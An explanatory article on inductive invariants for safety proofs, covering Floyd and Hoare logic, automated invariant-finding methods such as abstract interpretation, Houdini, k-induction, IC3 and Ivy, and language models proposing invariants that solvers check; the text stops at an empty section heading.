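# Inductive invariants: proving safety of programs, physical systems and systems with learned components

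## What is an inductive invariant, and why do safety proofs need one?

An inductive invariant is a condition on the state of a system that holds when the system starts, stays true through every step the system can take, and rules out every state the system is supposed to avoid. Such a condition lets us prove the system safe for runs of any length by examining only single steps. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1960s to prove programs correct, and later applied it to protocols in which several machines cooperate. Control engineers have a version for physical processes that change continuously. Researchers have recently begun to use it on systems in which a trained neural network chooses the actions.

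### States, steps and safety properties

The state of a system consists of the values of all the variables that determine what it can do next. For a program, these are the data in memory and the current position in the code. One or more states are start states. A transition, or step, takes the system from one state to the next, and a state is reachable if some run from a start state gets there in finitely many steps, possibly none. The past affects what the system can do next only through its current state. Lamport (2024) writes in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that a program does the right thing because it is in a correct state, regardless of how it got there.

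*Understanding IC3*, Bradley's account of a verification algorithm he invented, uses the example of a program with two integers, x and y. Both start at 1, and each step replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x, using the old values of x and y. The loop may run for any number of rounds. The sequence of states (x, y) starts with (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7), (5, 11). Each state in this program has exactly one successor. In most systems of interest, a state has several, because a user may type different things or two processes may take their turns in either order. The definitions then apply to every possible successor.

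A safety property is a statement that the system never reaches certain bad states. For this program, let the bad states be those in which y is zero or negative, so the property to prove is y ≥ 1. An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state, so proving the program safe means proving that y ≥ 1 is an invariant.

Talking only about single states is less restrictive than it may seem. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) used "safety" for claims about what a program is allowed to do and "liveness" for claims about what it must eventually do, and argued that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. Suppose we claim that a program given valid input never stops with a wrong answer. We can add a variable that records at the start whether the input was valid and never changes afterwards. The claim is then about single states: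 if the recorded input was valid and the program has stopped, the answer is correct.

### What testing and bounded checking leave out

The obvious way to check that y ≥ 1 is to run the program and watch y. Hoare wrote in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that programmers normally try a program on particular cases and, once a reasonably wide variety has worked, believe it will always work.

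With the unlimited integers of mathematics, y ≥ 1 is always true. If the same program runs on a machine that stores y in 32 bits and wraps around to negative numbers on overflow, the property holds for only the first 65,535 steps. On the next step, y exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value that fits, and becomes −2,147,450,879. A test of 60,000 steps would not find this failure or show how many more steps it would take to reach it.

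Bounded model checking encodes k successive transitions as a single logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any run of at most k steps ends in a bad state. Unlike testing, this covers all inputs and all orders of events within those k steps, but it does not rule out a bad state at step k + 1. If the system has finitely many states, checking up to a large enough k proves safety, because a shortest path to a bad state never visits the same state twice. That k can be impractically large, however, since two 32-bit variables alone allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states. Bradley rates the technique as strong at finding errors but "practically incomplete" as a way of proving that there are none.

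### The three conditions

Proof by induction gets around the length of the run. Write Init for the condition that picks out the start states, Next for the relation between a state and its possible successors, and Safe for the safety property. A prime marks the next state, so that Inv′ is the condition Inv applied to the values the variables have after the step. In this notation, which Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, also use, a condition Inv is an inductive invariant that proves Safe if it meets three requirements:

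1. Start condition: Init ⇒ Inv. Every start state satisfies Inv.
2. Step condition: Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′. If a state satisfies Inv, so does every state that one step from it can produce.
3. Safety condition: Inv ⇒ Safe. No state that satisfies Inv is bad.

(The sign ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Papers often call the step condition inductiveness or consecution, and the start condition initiation.)

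These conditions suffice to prove safety. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be any run that begins in a start state. By the start condition, s₀ satisfies Inv. If sₖ satisfies Inv and k < n, then sₖ₊₁ also satisfies Inv by the step condition, because the system can step from sₖ to sₖ₊₁. By induction, every state in the run satisfies Inv, so every state is safe by the safety condition. Since the run was arbitrary, no reachable state is bad.

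The number of steps appears only in the induction, which we need to do just once for all systems. For a particular system, we then have to prove three claims, each about one state or one pair of neighbouring states. For many systems, a computer can check these claims. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any values make a formula over numbers and other data true. To check the step condition, we use the solver to search for a state that satisfies Inv and has a successor that does not. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds.

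### A true property that fails the step condition

The natural first candidate for Inv is the safety property itself, which is y ≥ 1 for the program above. It meets the start condition, since y starts at 1, and trivially meets the safety condition, but it fails the step condition. The state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies y ≥ 1, but one step from it gives x = 0 and y = 1 + (−1) = 0.

A state like (−1, 1) is a counterexample to induction because it satisfies the candidate, but a step from it leads to a state that does not. The program never reaches (−1, 1), since x starts at 1 and only grows, so this state does not show a bug. The step condition still fails because it covers every state that satisfies the candidate, reachable or not, and the candidate y ≥ 1 does not restrict x. The property is true but too weak to be proved by induction on its own. Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive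 Invariance*, remarks that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive as they stand.

The remedy is to strengthen the candidate by adding conditions until the whole passes. The state (−1, 1) in the counterexample is impossible because its x is negative, which suggests adding x ≥ 0. The new candidate is "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1". The start condition holds because both variables start at 1. The step condition holds because, if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, the new x is x + 1, which is at least 1, and the new y is y + x, which is also at least 1. The safety condition holds because the candidate includes y ≥ 1. This proves safety for runs of any length.

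The invariant "x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1" would also have worked. A counterexample to induction does not always mean that the candidate needs strengthening. If the system can reach the state the counterexample starts from, the candidate is false in some real run, and if the candidate is the safety property itself, the system is unsafe. The solver's answer does not show whether the system can reach that state.

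Strengthening can go one piece at a time. In the example, x ≥ 0 passes the start and step conditions alone, so one can prove it first and then use it to prove y ≥ 1. This doesn't work in Bradley's companion example, where each step replaces x with x + y and y with y + x, again using old values. Neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 passes the step condition alone, since a step from x = 0 and y = −1 gives x = −1, and a step from x = −1 and y = 1 gives y = 0. The combined condition "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" does pass. The proof is not circular, because it assumes both halves in the state before the step and derives both in the state after it.

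On the 32-bit machine the property is false, so the proof should fail, and it does. The state x = 1, y = 2,147,483,647 satisfies "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1", but on a machine that wraps around, one step makes y negative. Hoare listed three ways a computer may treat overflow: the operation never completes, the result sticks at the largest number, or the result wraps around. The proof fails only under the third. The arithmetic is part of Next, so a proof holds only for the Next it used.

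### Floyd and Hoare

*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea of checking a program by local assertions to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing. Turing proposed that the programmer should supply "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole program would follow. He illustrated this with a routine for computing factorials, but did not state invariants for its loops.

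Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made the method general and exact. He drew programs as flowcharts, with a box for each command and arrows for the flow of control, and attached a proposition to every arrow. For each command, one must prove that if control enters along an arrow whose proposition is true, it leaves, if it leaves at all, along an arrow whose proposition is true. It follows by induction on the number of commands executed that if the proposition at the entrance is true at the start, each later proposition is true whenever control reaches its arrow. Floyd also defined a counterexample to a single command as values for the variables that make the proposition on the way in true and the one on the way out false. This is essentially what is now called a counterexample to induction. He credited the basic idea of the method to Perlis and Gorn. He also observed that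 if the programmer supplied a proposition at each entrance and at one point in every loop, a machine could fill in the others and try to carry out the proof.

Floyd's scheme uses many small propositions, one on each arrow, while the three conditions use a single Inv. Lamport's retrospective explains why the two are equivalent. Let π be a variable whose value is the arrow that control is currently on, and let P_a be the proposition on arrow a. Floyd's annotation then amounts to a single condition, the conjunction over all arrows a of "if π = a, then P_a", and Floyd's proof shows that this condition is inductive.

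Lamport's extension of the method to programs with several processes depends on treating the position in the code as part of the state. Suppose two processes each add 1 to a shared x, which starts at 0, and then stop. The claim that x = 2 once both have stopped fails the step condition, because if one process has stopped and x is 0, the other's step leaves both stopped with x = 1. The strengthened condition is that x equals the number of processes that have stopped, and stating it requires referring to where each process is in its code.

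Hoare's paper moved the method from flowcharts to program text. He introduced a notation for claims about pieces of code, which people now write {P} S {Q}: if P is true before S runs, then Q is true when S finishes. He then gave a rule for each construct of a small programming language. The one for loops is

If {P ∧ B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P ∧ ¬B}.

Here B is the test that keeps the loop going, S is the loop's body, and ¬B means that B is false. The part before the comma is the step condition, which requires that if P and B are both true, running S once leaves P true. The conclusion is that if P is true when the loop starts, then when the loop exits, after any number of rounds, P is still true and B is false. Apt and Olderog note that P later came to be called a loop invariant.

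Hoare's example divides a by b using only subtraction. It sets the remainder r to a and the quotient q to 0, and while b ≤ r it subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q. For a = 17 and b = 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7, 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2, 3. The loop invariant is a = r + b·q. It holds at the start because a = a + b·0, and each round preserves it because (r − b) + b·(q + 1) = r + b·q. Each round also needs the test b ≤ r, because all the numbers are non-negative integers and without the test the subtraction might have no result. On exit, the invariant gives a = r + b·q and the failed test gives r < b, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. The rule does not show that the loop ends, and when b = 0 it never does. Termination needs a separate argument, which for Floyd was a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease forever.

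Hoare's rules follow the structure of a program's text, so the proof of a long program splits into proofs of its parts. Lamport regards proofs in Hoare's logic and proofs by Floyd's method as mathematically equivalent, and says Hoare's version became standard because of this convenience. Finding the invariant still takes thought with either method. Apt and Olderog identify discovering a = r + b·q as essential to the division proof, and the rules do not produce it.

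### The strongest invariant, and why it seldom helps

Every safe system has an inductive invariant that proves it safe. Let Inv be "this state is reachable". Inv meets the start condition because every start state is reachable in zero steps, and it meets the step condition because a step from a reachable state leads to a reachable state. It excludes every bad state because no reachable state of a safe system is bad. Inv is also the strongest inductive invariant, meaning that it is true in the fewest states, because the soundness proof showed that any condition meeting the start and step conditions holds in every reachable state.

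For the x, y program, the reachable states are exactly the integer pairs with x ≥ 1 and y = 1 + x(x − 1)/2. The quantity y − x(x − 1)/2 starts at 1 and never changes, because a step turns it into (y + x) − (x + 1)x/2, which simplifies to y − x(x − 1)/2.

At the other extreme, the weakest inductive invariant includes every state from which no run leads to a bad one. For instance, it includes (−1, 2), which the program never reaches but which is harmless because the next states are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Every inductive invariant that proves the property lies between these two extremes. "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" includes (7, 1), though the program has y = 22 whenever x = 7, and it excludes (−1, 2). It describes neither the reachable states nor the harmless ones accurately, but it is short and can be checked using only addition and comparison.

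For most systems, nobody can work out a formula like the one with x(x − 1)/2. "This state is reachable" is always a correct invariant, but it is useless in a proof. It meets the start and step conditions by definition, and checking the safety condition, that no reachable state is bad, is the original question. Monniaux (2017), in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems*, points out that the set of reachable states is in general very complex, which is why automatic tools look for an invariant in a simpler class, such as a range for each variable or a set of linear inequalities. A safe system may have no suitable invariant in the chosen class, and whether it has one can be undecidable.

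The same gap appears in the theory of Hoare's logic. As Apt and Olderog recount, Stephen Cook proved that Hoare's rules are complete for programs with while loops, meaning that every true claim of the form {P} S {Q} has a proof, given all the true facts about the underlying data. But his theorem assumes that the language of assertions can describe the set of states a program can end in, for any program and any describable set of starting states. Without that assumption, a true claim may have no proof. Mitchell Wand gave an example in 1978 where the language could not express the intermediate assertions the proof would need.

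Even when a candidate is easy to write down, checking it can take far more computation than exploring the reachable states, because the step condition also covers states the system never visits. In a 2018 note, Lamport describes trying to check a candidate for the bakery algorithm, a scheme by which processes take turns, using TLC, a tool that enumerates states. With three processes and numbers from 0 to 4, TLC could check an ordinary invariant on a laptop in about 10 minutes, because it only had to visit the reachable states. To check the step condition, it had to start by listing every combination of values of the right type, about 1.6 × 10¹³, which was infeasible.

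He got around this by checking a random sample of those combinations. A counterexample in the sample shows that the candidate is not inductive, but, as he points out, failing to find one proves nothing. He tried this on five specifications. Two were correct ones into which he had deliberately put errors, and the sampling found the errors. The other three were old specifications of his own, with conditions that he had wrongly believed to be inductive when he wrote them.

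## How are invariants found for programs and protocols?

A computer can often check the start, step and safety conditions for a candidate invariant without help. Producing the candidate is the hard part. For a distributed protocol, in which several machines cooperate by exchanging messages, this often takes experts weeks to months, according to *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The methods differ mainly in where the candidate comes from and what happens when it fails a check.

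### Writing the invariant by hand

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer supplies the program, the safety property and a candidate invariant, and the verifier checks them using the SMT solver Z3. For example, for a loop that starts with i = 0 and adds 1 to i while i is below 100, the programmer writes the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ 100. The solver confirms that 0 is in this range, and that if i is in the range and below 100, then i + 1 is also in the range. When the loop exits, i is at least 100, so the invariant implies i = 100.

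Padon, Immerman and colleagues (2016), in *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants*, point out that this check is fully automatic when the program, the property and the invariant are all expressed in a decidable logic, one for which some algorithm always gives a correct yes or no. Outside such a logic, checking can fail too. Formulas that contain "for all" often force the solver to guess which cases to try. Padon, McMillan and colleagues, in *Ivy*, a paper on a protocol verification tool, describe correct proofs that fail because the solver's heuristics never try the case that matters, and say users find such failures hard to diagnose.

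Writing the annotations is the larger burden. In *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, Flanagan and Leino (2000) estimated that a programmer can annotate a few hundred lines of existing code an hour, or fewer if the code is unfamiliar. At 300 lines an hour, the largest program they worked with, which had 36,000 lines, would take three working weeks. They regarded programmers' reluctance to write annotations as the main obstacle to adopting their checker.

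### What no search can guarantee

An automatic tool searches some language L of formulas, such as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", for an inductive invariant that proves the property. L may not contain one, even if the system is safe.

*Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (Shoham, 2018) gives a short program in which every step and the safety claim are linear, but no quantifier-free linear formula is an inductive invariant that proves the claim. The program takes an integer x > 0 and sets z₁ = x, z₂ = 2x and y₁ = y₂ = 0. One loop counts z₁ down to 0 and adds x to y₁ each time, and the second does the same with z₂ and y₂. At the end y₁ is x² and y₂ is 2x², so the program always ends with y₂ = 2y₁, which is the claim to be proved.

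Suppose there were such a formula. We can rewrite it as a finite list of alternatives, each a conjunction of linear inequalities. When the first loop ends, the values of (x, z₂, y₁) are (n, 2n, n²), where n can be any positive integer. There are infinitely many even n and only finitely many alternatives, so two different even values of n must satisfy the same alternative. Say they are 2 and 4, which give the points (2, 4, 4) and (4, 8, 16). A conjunction of linear inequalities that holds at two points also holds at their midpoint, here (3, 6, 10). From that state the second loop adds 3 six times, which makes y₂ = 18, while 2y₁ = 20. The supposed invariant therefore holds in a state that leads to a bad one. Any other pair n and m fails in the same way, because y₂ and 2y₁ end up differing by (n − m)²/2.

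Shoham then runs this program side by side with a counter machine, a simple kind of computer for which no algorithm can always decide whether it will halt. The combined program stops when the machine halts. If the machine halts after k steps, finitely many linear cases describe every reachable state, so a linear invariant exists. If it never halts, the midpoint argument applies and no linear invariant exists. The combined program is safe either way, but an algorithm that could always determine whether it has a linear invariant would solve the halting problem.

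Padon, Immerman and colleagues had already used a similar construction for formulas with quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists". They call an invariant universal if it uses only "for all" at the front, and alternation-free if it combines universal and purely existential formulas with "and", "or" and "not". Their results are:

| Systems | Invariants allowed | Is there an algorithm that always determines whether one exists? |
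|---|---|---|
| Programs on singly linked lists | Universal | Yes |
| Programs on singly linked lists | Alternation-free | No |
| Systems with one binary relation on which no axioms are imposed | Universal | No |

Checking a given candidate is decidable in all three settings, so the two negative results show that finding an invariant can be harder than checking one. The positive result is surprising because the safety of these list programs is undecidable.

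The algorithm behind the positive result works backwards from the bad states. A universal formula that holds in a state also holds in any smaller state made by removing list cells, so a universal invariant that excludes a state must also exclude every larger state containing it. The algorithm starts with the bad states, adds all larger ones, then adds every state that can step into the set, and repeats both steps. For linked lists, Kruskal's tree theorem guarantees that the set eventually stops growing. If it then contains a start state, no universal invariant exists. Otherwise, the states outside the set form a universal invariant. The running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

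A tool can still succeed on particular programs despite undecidability. Where checking is decidable, it could enumerate the formulas in L and test each one, and it would eventually find an invariant if L contained any. But it can't always recognise when L contains none. Padon and colleagues consider it valuable to know this when possible. In their limited experience, systems researchers were willing to change a program if the verifier clearly explained why no invariant of the allowed kind existed, whereas a warning that the program "may not satisfy" the property gives them nothing to act on.

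### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in the 1970s. It runs the program on simplified descriptions of sets of states, such as one interval per variable, and always rounds outwards so that the descriptions include every reachable state.

For the loop that counts to 100, the description can be an interval for i at the top of the loop. It starts as [0, 0]. Each round takes the values in the interval that are below 100, adds 1, and forms the smallest interval that contains both the results and the starting value 0. This gives [0, 1], then [0, 2], and after 100 rounds [0, 100], which no longer changes. An interval that stops changing is an inductive invariant because it contains the starting value and every value that a step can produce from a value in the interval.

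A hundred rounds is tolerable, but with no fixed limit on the loop, the interval would keep growing forever. Widening forces the analysis to stop by replacing any bound that has moved since the last round with infinity, so [0, 0] followed by [0, 1] becomes [0, ∞). The next round takes the values from 0 to 99, adds 1 and includes the initial value 0, which gives [0, 100]. This lies inside [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) is already an inductive invariant, but it shows only that i ≥ 100 on exit. Narrowing then replaces the infinite bound with 100. Another round on [0, 100] yields [0, 100] again, so the tool has found the invariant that the Dafny programmer wrote by hand.

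Narrowing doesn't always recover the precision that widening loses. If the loop's test is i ≠ 100 instead of i < 100, the program behaves identically and [0, 100] is still an inductive invariant. But the smallest interval containing every value in [0, ∞) except 100 is still [0, ∞), so narrowing finds no finite upper bound.

Intervals are enough to prove y ≥ 1 for the x, y program in Bradley's account. Both variables start in [1, 1] and are in [1, 2] after one round, and widening then extends both intervals to [1, ∞), which is inductive. Intervals cannot prove i = j for a loop that adds 1 to both i and j, because separate intervals for i and j cannot relate one variable to the other. Tools can use richer descriptions, such as linear equations between variables, but these take more computation. When the description is too coarse, the tool raises a false alarm.

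### Houdini

Flanagan and Leino's annotation assistant, Houdini, starts with many guesses and deletes those that fail. On the x, y program, suppose the guesses are x ≥ 0, x ≤ 1, y ≥ 1 and x = y. All four hold at the start, (1, 1). The solver assumes all four before a step and checks each one after it. The only state that satisfies all four is (1, 1), which steps to (2, 2), so x ≤ 1 fails and Houdini deletes it. In the second round, the solver assumes the remaining three. The state (2, 2) satisfies them and steps to (3, 4), so x = y fails and is deleted too. In the third round, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 both hold after the step, so together they are the invariant.

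The guess x = y survived the first round only because that round still assumed x ≤ 1, so the loop must repeat until a round deletes nothing. It must stop, since every round but the last deletes at least one guess from a finite list. If some subset of the guesses is inductive, every round assumes all of that subset, so none of its members is ever deleted. Houdini therefore ends with the unique largest inductive subset.

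Houdini's results depend on its guesses, which it generates from the program text. For each integer field, for example, it guesses comparisons with −1, 0, 1 and other integer fields, using all six comparison operators. It includes contradictory pairs such as f < 0 and f ≥ 0 because at least one of them will fail the check. Houdini checks its guesses with ESC/Java, a tool that looks for errors in Java programs. Flanagan and Leino counted ESC/Java's warnings before and after Houdini added annotations. The count fell from 56 to 11 in a 500-line program, from 252 to 41 in a 2,000-line program, and from 1,250 to 545 in an 11,000-line email client.

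These figures measure the reduction in warnings and do not prove that the programs are safe. ESC/Java misses some genuine errors by design. Houdini also assumed by default that pointers returned by library code it could not analyse were never null. Flanagan and Leino admit that this assumption is unsound, and chose it because cautious assumptions produced too many false alarms.

### Templates with unknown coefficients

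Houdini can only keep or delete the candidate invariants on its list, whereas a template has unknown coefficients to solve for. For the x, y program, one template is ax + by + c ≥ 0, and the task is to find values of a, b and c that make it inductive.

The start state (1, 1) requires a + b + c ≥ 0. The step replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x, so the template after the step reads (a + b)x + by + (a + c) ≥ 0. This has to follow from ax + by + c ≥ 0 for every x and y. A standard result on linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma, turns "for every x and y" into equations: over the real numbers, one satisfiable linear inequality implies another exactly when the second is a non-negative multiple λ of the first plus a non-negative constant μ. Matching coefficients gives

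a + b = λa, b = λb, a + c = λc + μ.

If b were not 0, the second equation would force λ = 1, and the first would then force b = 0. So b is 0 and the template involves only x, which leaves λ = 1 and μ = a ≥ 0. The solutions are x ≥ 1 and every weaker lower bound on x.

A solution is useful only if it helps to prove y ≥ 1. Bradley describes using the counterexample to induction, here (−1, 1), to find such a solution. The tool requires the template to be false at that point, which means −a + b + c < 0. The choice a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 meets every requirement and gives x ≥ 0, the fact missing from the proof of y ≥ 1. Without the counterexample, a tool that enumerates solutions computes the strongest description the template allows, which may be far stronger than necessary to prove the property.

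The unknown λ multiplies the unknowns a, b and c, so the equations are no longer linear and become hard to solve as variables are added. Someone also has to choose the template's shape. No template made of linear inequalities works for Shoham's program, however many inequalities it combines.

### k-induction

k-induction keeps the property as it is and strengthens the assumption about the past. The solver assumes that k consecutive states satisfy it, instead of one, and shows that the state after them does. Bounded model checking covers the first k states of every run.

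A program that starts with a = b = 1 and replaces (a, b) with (b, a + b) in each step produces the Fibonacci numbers in b. The property b ≥ 1 fails the ordinary step condition, because (−1, 1) steps to (1, 0). It passes with k = 2, because if two consecutive states satisfy it, then b ≥ 1 and a + b ≥ 1, so the value of b in the third state is b + (a + b), which is at least 2. Assuming the property for a second state provides the condition on a that would otherwise have to be invented.

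On the x, y program, k-induction fails for every k. The program never reaches the state x = −k, y = k(k + 1)/2, but a run from that state keeps y at 1 or more for k states before y reaches 0. Each step subtracts less from y than the one before. For k = 3, the run is (−3, 6), (−2, 3), (−1, 1), (0, 0). In a finite-state system, some k always works if the check ignores runs that repeat a state, but that k can be too large to use, as with bounded model checking.

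K-induction reuses the machinery of bounded model checking, so one tool can look for errors and proofs together. The survey *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), co-written by the lead developer of the verifier ESBMC, lists ESBMC, CPAchecker and 2LS as software verifiers that include k-induction.

### IC3

Bradley published IC3 in 2011. According to the University of Waterloo's *Unbounded Model Checking*, Eén, Mishchenko and Brayton reimplemented it the same year as property-directed reachability (PDR), and people use both names. Somenzi and Bradley's *IC3* describes the algorithm as building a proof from a sequence of small, relatively easy lemmas, each derived from a counterexample to induction.

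IC3 keeps a list of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames. F₀ describes the start states. Each later frame Fᵢ holds in every state the system can reach in at most i steps, and usually in many others. Any step from a state in Fᵢ leads to a state in Fᵢ₊₁. IC3 strengthens the frames one fact at a time. When two neighbouring frames become equal, every step from a state in that frame leads back into it, so the frame is an inductive invariant.

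Bradley eliminates (−1, 1) from the x, y program with the template method that preceded IC3. With frames, the run goes as follows.

1. F₀ is "x = 1 and y = 1". Its only successor is (2, 2), which satisfies y ≥ 1, so F₁ starts out as y ≥ 1.
2. The solver looks for a state in F₁ with a successor where y ≤ 0, and returns (−1, 1).
3. IC3 looks for a fact that excludes (−1, 1). To be different from this state, a state must satisfy at least one of x ≥ 0, x ≤ −2, y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 0. The fact is a selection of these joined by "or", and it must hold at the start. Only x ≥ 0 is true at (1, 1), so the shortest candidate is x ≥ 0 alone.
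4. The solver checks that a step from any state with y ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0 leads to a state with x ≥ 0. It does, since x only grows. IC3 adds x ≥ 0 to F₁, which becomes "y ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0".
5. No state in F₁ now has a bad successor. IC3 opens F₂ with y ≥ 1 and tries to carry x ≥ 0 forward into it. This succeeds, F₁ and F₂ are equal, and the proof is complete.

IC3 needs to shorten the fact in the third step. If it excluded only the single state (−1, 1), the solver could return (−2, 1) next, then (−3, 1), and so on without end. On finite-state hardware, for which Bradley designed the algorithm, a run always ends. With unlimited integers it may not, and whether it does depends on how well the tool generalises from each state. The run above generalises by splitting x = −1 into inequalities, which is one of several options.

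In this example x ≥ 0 was inductive by itself. The frames matter more when two missing facts depend on each other. This happens if we add a third variable z, start all three at 1, and have each step replace x with x + z, y with y + x and z with z + x. Proving y ≥ 1 requires x ≥ 0, which requires z ≥ 0, which requires x ≥ 0 again. Neither x ≥ 0 nor z ≥ 0 passes the step condition with only y ≥ 1 to support it. IC3 can still add x ≥ 0 to F₁, because the only state one step from the start is (2, 2, 2). When it tries to extend x ≥ 0 to F₂, the solver returns a counterexample with x = 0 and z = −1. IC3 excludes that state by adding z ≥ 0, which passes because F₁ already contains x ≥ 0. Now x ≥ 0 passes too, because F₁ contains z ≥ 0, and F₁ and F₂ coincide.

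If the chain of obstacles leads back to a start state, IC3 has found a real run that ends in a bad state. Each query is small, so IC3 needs less memory than bounded model checking and methods derived from it.

### Protocols with any number of machines

A protocol has to be safe for any number of machines, so its state is a collection of relations among machines, and its invariants need the quantifier "for all".

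A small example comes from the tutorial for Ivy, a tool that Padon, McMillan and colleagues developed. There are clients and servers, any number of each. Every server has a semaphore, a flag that is up when the server is free. At the start all semaphores are up and no client has a link to any server. The protocol has two actions:

- connect(x, y) requires that server y's semaphore is up. It links client x to y and puts the semaphore down.
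- disconnect(x, y) requires a link between x and y. It removes the link and puts the semaphore up.

The safety property is that no two different clients have links to the same server. Ivy checks it and reports that connect breaks the step condition. The counterexample has two clients and one server, with one client linked to the server and the semaphore nonetheless up, so the second client can connect. This state is unreachable, and the cause is the combination of a link with a raised semaphore. Ruling that out completes the invariant:

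for all clients X, Z and servers Y: not (X ≠ Z and link(X, Y) and link(Z, Y)), and not (link(X, Y) and semaphore(Y)).

The two halves are inductive only together. The connect action preserves the first half because, by the second, a server with a raised semaphore has no clients. The disconnect action preserves the second half because, by the first, the departing client was the server's only one. The variables range over all clients and servers, so one check covers networks of every size.

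Ivy can generate the added fact by turning the counterexample's clients and servers into "for all" variables. Its first version also mentions the second client, which is unnecessary but harmless. The user can delete that detail, or have Ivy check whether a shorter version holds for, say, four steps. This check can show that the shorter version is false, but it can't prove it true, so the shorter version must still pass the step condition.

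To keep every check decidable, Ivy forbids arithmetic in models and allows only some functions. Working within these limits takes some ingenuity for a protocol that elects a leader in a ring. Each node has a unique number and sends it to its neighbour, nodes pass on only numbers higher than their own, and a node that gets its own number back becomes leader. The model cannot number the positions in the ring, so it uses a relation for "y lies between x and z" and gives axioms for it. Proving that there is at most one leader required three further facts, which a user found with Ivy in three rounds: a leader has the highest number, only the highest number can return to its owner, and no number can get past a node with a higher one. Before that, a search limited to four steps had shown that the model omitted the requirement that the nodes' numbers be unique.

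Other tools try to find invariants without the user's help. Cao and colleagues compared four of them on 29 protocols (28 for Endive) to evaluate their own competing tool, which adds a language model. They ran all the tools on one laptop, with a limit of ten minutes per protocol and two hours for the two hardest.

| Tool | How it searches | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| IC3PO | IC3, extended to exploit the fact that machines are interchangeable | 26 of 29 |
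| Endive | Eliminates counterexamples to induction with conditions from a pool that a person prepares | 24 of 28 |
| SWISS | Goes through all formulas that fit given templates | 17 of 29 |
| DistAI | Guesses universal facts from simulated runs and weakens them until they pass | 13 of 29 |

When IC3PO succeeds, it usually takes seconds, but it needs models written in a decidable logic, and Cao and colleagues consider it less suited to invariants that involve ordering or arithmetic. Endive accepts models in TLA+, a general specification language, but an expert must supply the building blocks for each protocol, which is much of the work of finding the invariant. SWISS ran out of time on a lock server that IC3PO solved in two seconds. DistAI stopped with an error on 15 protocols, so the number it solved is a poor measure of what its approach could do. Its invariants can also be long. For a two-phase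 commit protocol, DistAI's invariant had 305 clauses and IC3PO's had 11.

None of the four solved MongoLoglessDynamicRaft, an industrial-scale protocol for changing which machines belong to a group. IC3PO and SWISS also timed out after two hours on a variant of Paxos, a well-known protocol by which machines agree on a value.

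## Can language models write the invariants?

Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write candidate invariants. Nobody has to trust the model, because the start, step and safety conditions do not depend on where Inv came from. A candidate that passes all three proves the property just as firmly as an expert's invariant would. Checking a bad candidate only wastes time. Kamath (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, applied this guess-and-check method to general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

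The same division of labour works for whole proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker can be small. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, it is a short piece of code called the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

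This protection covers only the invariant and the proof. A mistake in the start states, the step relation or the safety property changes what is being proved. For example, if someone writes contradictory start conditions, the modelled system has no start state. The condition "false", which no state satisfies, then passes all three checks and proves any property.

### Proposing, checking and repairing

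The usual loop starts with a prompt that contains the program and the property. The model returns a candidate invariant, and a solver checks the three conditions. If one fails, the tool adds the failure to the next prompt, often as a counterexample with concrete values. The loop repeats until a candidate passes or the tool reaches its limit.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the form of the feedback matters. A program starts with a = 0 and a positive number m. A loop runs j from 1 to m, unpredictably adding 1 to a or subtracting 1 each time. The claim to prove is that −m ≤ a ≤ m when the loop ends. GPT-4o proposed −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1, together with j ≥ 1 and m > 0.

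All of these are true and pass the start and step conditions, but they do not imply the claim. In the state m = 1, j = 5, a = 4, they all hold and the loop has ended because j > m, but a is greater than m. The candidate lacks an upper bound on j.

When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the bound on a with the claim itself, −m ≤ a ≤ m. That fails the step condition, since from m = 1, j = 1, a = 1 the loop can make a equal to 2. Their tool, LORIS, instead asks the model to prove in ordinary language that its candidate is sufficient. A language model then translates the key steps of this proof into logical implications, and a solver checks each one. In this example, one step went from j > m to j = m + 1, which doesn't follow. When told about this step, the model added j ≤ m + 1, and the proof succeeded.

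### Results on small loops

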